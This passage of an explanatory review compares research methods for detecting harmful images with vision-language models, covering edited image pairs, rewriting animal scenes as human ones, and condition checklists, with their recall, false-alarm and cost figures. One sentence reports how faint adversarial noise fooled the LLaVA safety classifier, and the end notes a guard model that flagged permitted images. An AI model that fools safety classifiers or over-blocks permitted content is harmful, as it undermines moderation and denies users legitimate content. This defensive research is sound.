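| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behavior | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |

A developer who tested only on familiar images would have chosen the weighted sums, which did worst on four of the five outside collections. Qu and colleagues report outside averages of 0.752 for the weighted sums and 0.836 for PerspectiveVision. The plain means of the five scores are lower, at 0.703 and 0.815, and the gap between them is wider.

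The VLM may not explain all of the improvement, however. The adjusted phrases also use CLIP, and their outside mean is 0.802, so CLIP's embeddings evidently contained enough information for most of these images. The weighted sums had probably learned peculiarities of the benchmark. PerspectiveVision also did best where a body part, an injury or a violent act shows the harm. It scored only 0.557 on the Socio-Moral Image Database, which includes degradation and inequality.

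PerspectiveVision was also much harder to fool with faint, deliberately chosen noise. It kept 93% of its correct verdicts on the held-out images under the same algorithm that had left the original LLaVA with 59% to 71% of its own.

### Training on pairs that differ in one detail

The sensitivity test can also supply training data. In one example that Helbling and colleagues gave their instruction-writing model, a child sits in a classroom with a lit cigarette, and the edit replaces the cigarette with a pencil while keeping everything else the same, including the lighting.

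The training penalty described earlier shows why such a pair is useful. A classifier that relies on lighting must give both pictures the same score p, so its total penalty for the pair is

−log p − log(1 − p)

A classifier that ignores the cigarette gives both pictures the same score p, so its total penalty is at least 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, with the minimum at p = 0.5. A classifier that uses the cigarette could score the two pictures 0.95 and 0.05, for a total penalty of about 0.10. Without the edited picture, the two classifiers might have received the same penalty.

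Helbling and colleagues trained linear classifiers on embeddings from four encoders, using only 2 to 32 examples per class, with and without edited safe versions of the unsafe images. Adding the edited images improved results on held-out ordinary images. The paper shows the gains only as curves, and some of the improvement may come from having more training images. One of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained without text and can't process a written reason why an image is harmful, but the researchers could convey that reason through the pairs of unsafe and edited images.

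Making the 1,510 pairs took about three days on four powerful graphics processors, or roughly 11 minutes of processor time per pair, plus the time people spent checking the edits. The finished classifier takes no more computation to run than one trained without pairs.

Piao and colleagues tried edited pairs on a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program rewards the correct ones, and the training makes rewarded answers more likely. The researchers tested the model on their 62 pairs under five policies and averaged its scores:

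| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Trained on LlavaGuard's images | 0.456 |
| Trained with edited images | 0.494 |

The edited images raised the score by 0.038 compared with the same training without them, but by only 0.007 compared with no training, so they mainly made up for damage that the training had done. The edited picture in each pair is the one meant to be safe, and the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the model could have learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. Helbling and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on unedited images.

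Training on detailed descriptions helped much more. On *UnsafeBench*, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 rose from 0.417 to 0.670 after Piao and colleagues trained it on descriptions with the explicit details restored, and to 0.722 after they added reinforcement learning. Training without the restored details raised F1 only to 0.532. The original model may therefore have done poorly largely because it had not learned to describe harmful content.

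The score for hate doubled, from 0.245 to 0.506, but remained slightly below Q16's 0.533. The average on four tests of general ability fell from 56.9% to 53.1%. The method also needed about 100,000 harmful images, far more than any other method here.

### Describe, rewrite, then judge

Chu and colleagues found a way to improve the detection of hateful animal scenes without any training. It uses three calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash. Suppose that a user uploads a harmless cartoon in which several cats clean a pavement together, one of them in religious dress:

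1. The first call describes the scene, clothing, props, actions and any text, without focusing on the species. The result might be "Several characters kneel on a pavement with brushes. One wears religious dress. All are smiling."
2. The second call replaces the characters with people and keeps everything else, so the text now begins "Several people kneel on a pavement".
3. The third call reads only the new text and decides whether the scene is hateful. Nobody in it is mocked or singled out, so the answer should be no.

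The test used 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless pictures of animals and LABUBU characters. The researchers left out 13 of the 65 hateful scenes because they needed those 13 to train another detector.

| Procedure with Gemini | Hateful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the picture directly | 66.9% | about 5 |
| Describe it, then judge the text | 69.2% | about 170 |
| Describe it, rewrite it, then judge | 92.7% | 3 |

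The first two false-alarm counts are calculated from the published recall and F1. Turning the picture into text barely improved recall and produced many more false alarms. Replacing the animals with people raised recall by 23.5 percentage points and removed nearly all of those false alarms. It isn't clear why descriptions without people caused so many.

The result also helps explain the original failures. Gemini could describe most of the degrading scenes in enough detail to classify them as hateful once the text mentioned people. It must therefore have detected the important details and been able to interpret them, but failed to apply that ability to animals.

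The method still missed 255 hateful images, in some cases because the first description left out a small prop or background text, and in others because the rewriting lost the hateful meaning. For example, if the description of the mocking version of the cat cartoon omits the kneeling cat's hat and coat, the third call receives only a description of a crowd laughing at someone scrubbing a pavement. It can detect cruelty, but nothing in the text connects the cruelty to religion, and it has no access to the picture. Models that tend to leave out explicit details, such as Qwen2.5-VL, may lose even more at this stage.

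Recall was similar for every character, from 91.1% for cats to 94.3% for pigs, so the method would probably work for other animals that stand in for people. It could do harm when the choice of animal is the insult. If a cartoonist draws an ethnic group as rats, the first call plays down the species and the second removes it, so the comparison to vermin may disappear. The test included no rats or apes.

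The description step might help with artistic style, because a text description leaves out brushstrokes and film grain unless the model mentions them. Checking this would require a separate test with matched photographs and paintings. The rewriting step would not help with a hidden symbol or a false certificate, which have no characters to replace.

### Better instructions and a specialized model

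A version of the same idea that uses less computation puts all the steps into one call. Chu and colleagues gave four detectors examples of how hateful content can appear and asked them to judge whether the scene would be hateful with people in it. The table shows the share of hateful images each detector flagged.

| Detector | Basic definition of hate | Better instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 28.8% | 64.4% |
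| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 66.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 79.3% |

LlavaGuard's recall more than doubled with no change to the model, so its encoder must have been passing on useful evidence from many of the images the model had missed. GPT-5.5 gained little, perhaps because it was already making the comparison with people in the easier cases. Gemini flagged 81.4% with one call and 92.7% with three, so separating the steps raised the rate further.

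The researchers also trained a small VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, to carry out the three steps in a single call. It first learned from worked answers that Gemini had written using the annotators' labels and explanations. It then went through reinforcement learning, writing eight answers per picture, with this reward for each answer:

reward = 0.7 × correct verdict + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × checklist covered + 0.1 × correct target group

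Each term is at most 1. An answer that gets everything right except the target group scores 0.9, and one that gets only the verdict wrong scores 0.3. The scoring therefore rewards a correct verdict most, but it also rewards identifying whom the picture attacks.

Recall was 85.3% after the first stage and 97.2% after the second. The training used only 698 hateful and 640 harmless images. No scene appeared in both the training set and the test set, even in a different version, and the training set had no pictures of LABUBU. The detector still flagged 96.6% of the hateful LABUBU images, so it had learned more than a list of characters and scenes.

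This is the best evidence of generalization among these methods, but the test material was still close to the training material. The scenes in both came from the same two sources, and the same image generators produced the pictures. The harmless pictures were not matched to the hateful ones, so the detector could have separated many of them by mood. Chu and colleagues give no score for Qwen3.5-4B before training. The test also has no pictures of people, and training might have made the specialized detector worse at judging those.

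The small model flagged about 50 of the 3,650 harmless images, or 1.3%, compared with three for the three-call method. On a platform where hate is rare, that could outweigh its higher recall. Suppose that users post a million cartoons of animal characters, 1,000 of which are hateful, and that both error rates stay the same:

| Method | Hateful cartoons caught | Harmless cartoons flagged |
|---|---|---|
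| Three calls to Gemini | 927 | about 800 |
| Specialized small model | 972 | about 13,000 |

The small model would catch 45 more hateful cartoons but also raise about 12,000 more false alarms. The exact numbers are uncertain, especially because the rate for Gemini is based on only three errors. The developers could also raise the small model's cut-off to reduce false alarms, though this would lower recall somewhat.

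### Checking one condition at a time

Zhu and colleagues developed a different procedure for images that are harmful because of what they help people do. They wrote three conditions and an exception for each of their five harmful functions. An image counts as unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one function and that function's exception doesn't apply.

The conditions for fabricated evidence work as follows on the water certificate from the previous section:

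| Question | False certificate | Corrected certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone use it as evidence of something? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain visible signs of falsification? | Yes, it says "pass" but the measurements exceed the limits | No |
| Is it presented as usable proof? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it clearly marked as a specimen or exercise? | No | No |
| Verdict | Unsafe | Safe |

The second question makes the model compare parts of the image.

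The procedure first checks all five functions in one call, using the image and enlarged views of its details. If the verdict is "unsafe", the procedure stops. Otherwise, another call looks for evidence that the first one missed, and a further call verifies anything it finds. An image that still looks safe goes through a second round.

With detailed conditions instead of a general policy, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 62.6% to 90.8%, and the smaller Qwen3-VL's rose from 49.8% to 80.4%. Neither model flagged any of the 200 harmless controls. Qwen3-VL with the detailed conditions had higher recall than GPT-5.4 with the general policy, so the procedure made more difference than the choice of model.

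However, the new procedure differs from the old one in several ways at once. Enlarged views make small text easier to read, and only images that look safe get another check. If a model caught 62.6% of harmful images on each look and its errors were unrelated, three looks would catch

1 − (1 − 0.626)³ ≈ 94.8%

without any new conditions. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same image, so extra looks probably explain only part of the gain. To measure that part, the researchers could run the general policy with the same number of looks and the same enlarged views.

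Zhu and colleagues also wrote the conditions for the same five functions they used to create the test images. The result shows that a model can check relations between parts when someone specifies what to compare, but not that it could identify what to compare in a sixth kind of harmful image.

This procedure can require more calls than its published average suggests. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 1.57 calls per image, but under their rules an image classified as safe needs at least three. With GPT-5.4, the 200 harmless images and the 46 missed harmful ones would need at least 738 calls, and the other 454 at least one each. That makes at least 1,192 calls for 700 images, or about 1.70 each, so the published average can't describe the whole test set. It might cover only the harmful images. On a platform where nearly all images are harmless, the average would be three or more.

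### What the improvements cost and how far they reach

The next table compares the work each method requires with the most unfamiliar material in its test.

| Method | Preparation | Calls per image | Most unfamiliar material tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | About 8,100 labeled images | 1 | Five outside collections |
| Edited pairs for small classifiers | Editing, automatic checks and human review | 1, with no language model | New images from the same collection |
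| Describe, rewrite, judge | Three sets of instructions | 3 | Hateful scenes with five characters |
| Better instructions | One set of instructions | 1 | Hateful scenes with five characters |
| Specialized small model | 1,338 labeled images | 1 | New scenes and one new character |
| Separate conditions | Conditions for each harmful function | 1 to 5 | New images with the same five functions |

The number of calls is a rough guide to cost, because one call to a 4-billion-parameter model is usually much cheaper than one to a large commercial model. A platform could save money by running a cheap detector first and sending only suspicious images to an expensive one, but any harmful images the first detector missed would never reach the second. If Q16 were the first detector for the animal cartoons and the three-call method the second, total recall could not exceed Q16's 57%.

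PerspectiveVision had the broadest test and needed the second-most labels, behind the method based on detailed descriptions. The two methods based on rewriting or separate conditions need no training, but someone has to know in advance where the detector fails and write instructions for it. That makes them closer to targeted repairs, even though they use general abilities the models already had.

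### The abilities a detector needs

To flag the cat cartoon of the pavement scene for the right reason, a detector has to recognize the scene in a drawn style, relate the kneeling cat to the laughing crowd, know what the hat and coat stand for, and apply the platform's rule. An error in any of these can produce a wrong verdict. If a detector managed each one 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would get all four right in only

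0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of cases.

The evidence that these methods help is weakest for recognizing content across styles, because none of the tests compared the same scene in different media. More varied training images should help with the styles they include. But training on stylized photographs mostly taught networks to ignore texture, and did little to help them relate the parts of an object.

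Edited pairs and separate conditions are both meant to make a detector judge how the parts of an image relate. Pairs train the model to learn which detail matters, while a condition specifies what to check. Pairs may work better for harms that nobody has described in advance, but only if an image editor can add or remove those harms cleanly.

The methods mostly draw on what a model has already learned about symbols. Replacing cats with people helped Gemini because it had already learned the racist stereotypes in the scenes. The same step would not teach it the meaning of a local song or a tractor, as in the Knin cartoon. Rewarding a model for naming the target group encourages it to search for such meanings, but the information still has to come from training data, the policy or a person who knows the context.

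Applying a stated policy is a separate ability, and training can destroy it. When Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce fixed answers under their most permissive policy, it called every image safe and scored zero under the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same policy left those scores close to their starting values. With a larger training set, a guard model trained on fixed answers averaged 36% on tests of general ability, while one trained on the same data with reinforcement learning averaged 57%, about the same as the original Qwen2.5-VL.

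But a model can keep its ability to follow instructions and still follow an unusual policy poorly. Even the version trained with edited images flagged about 46% of the test pictures under the policy that permitted all of them.
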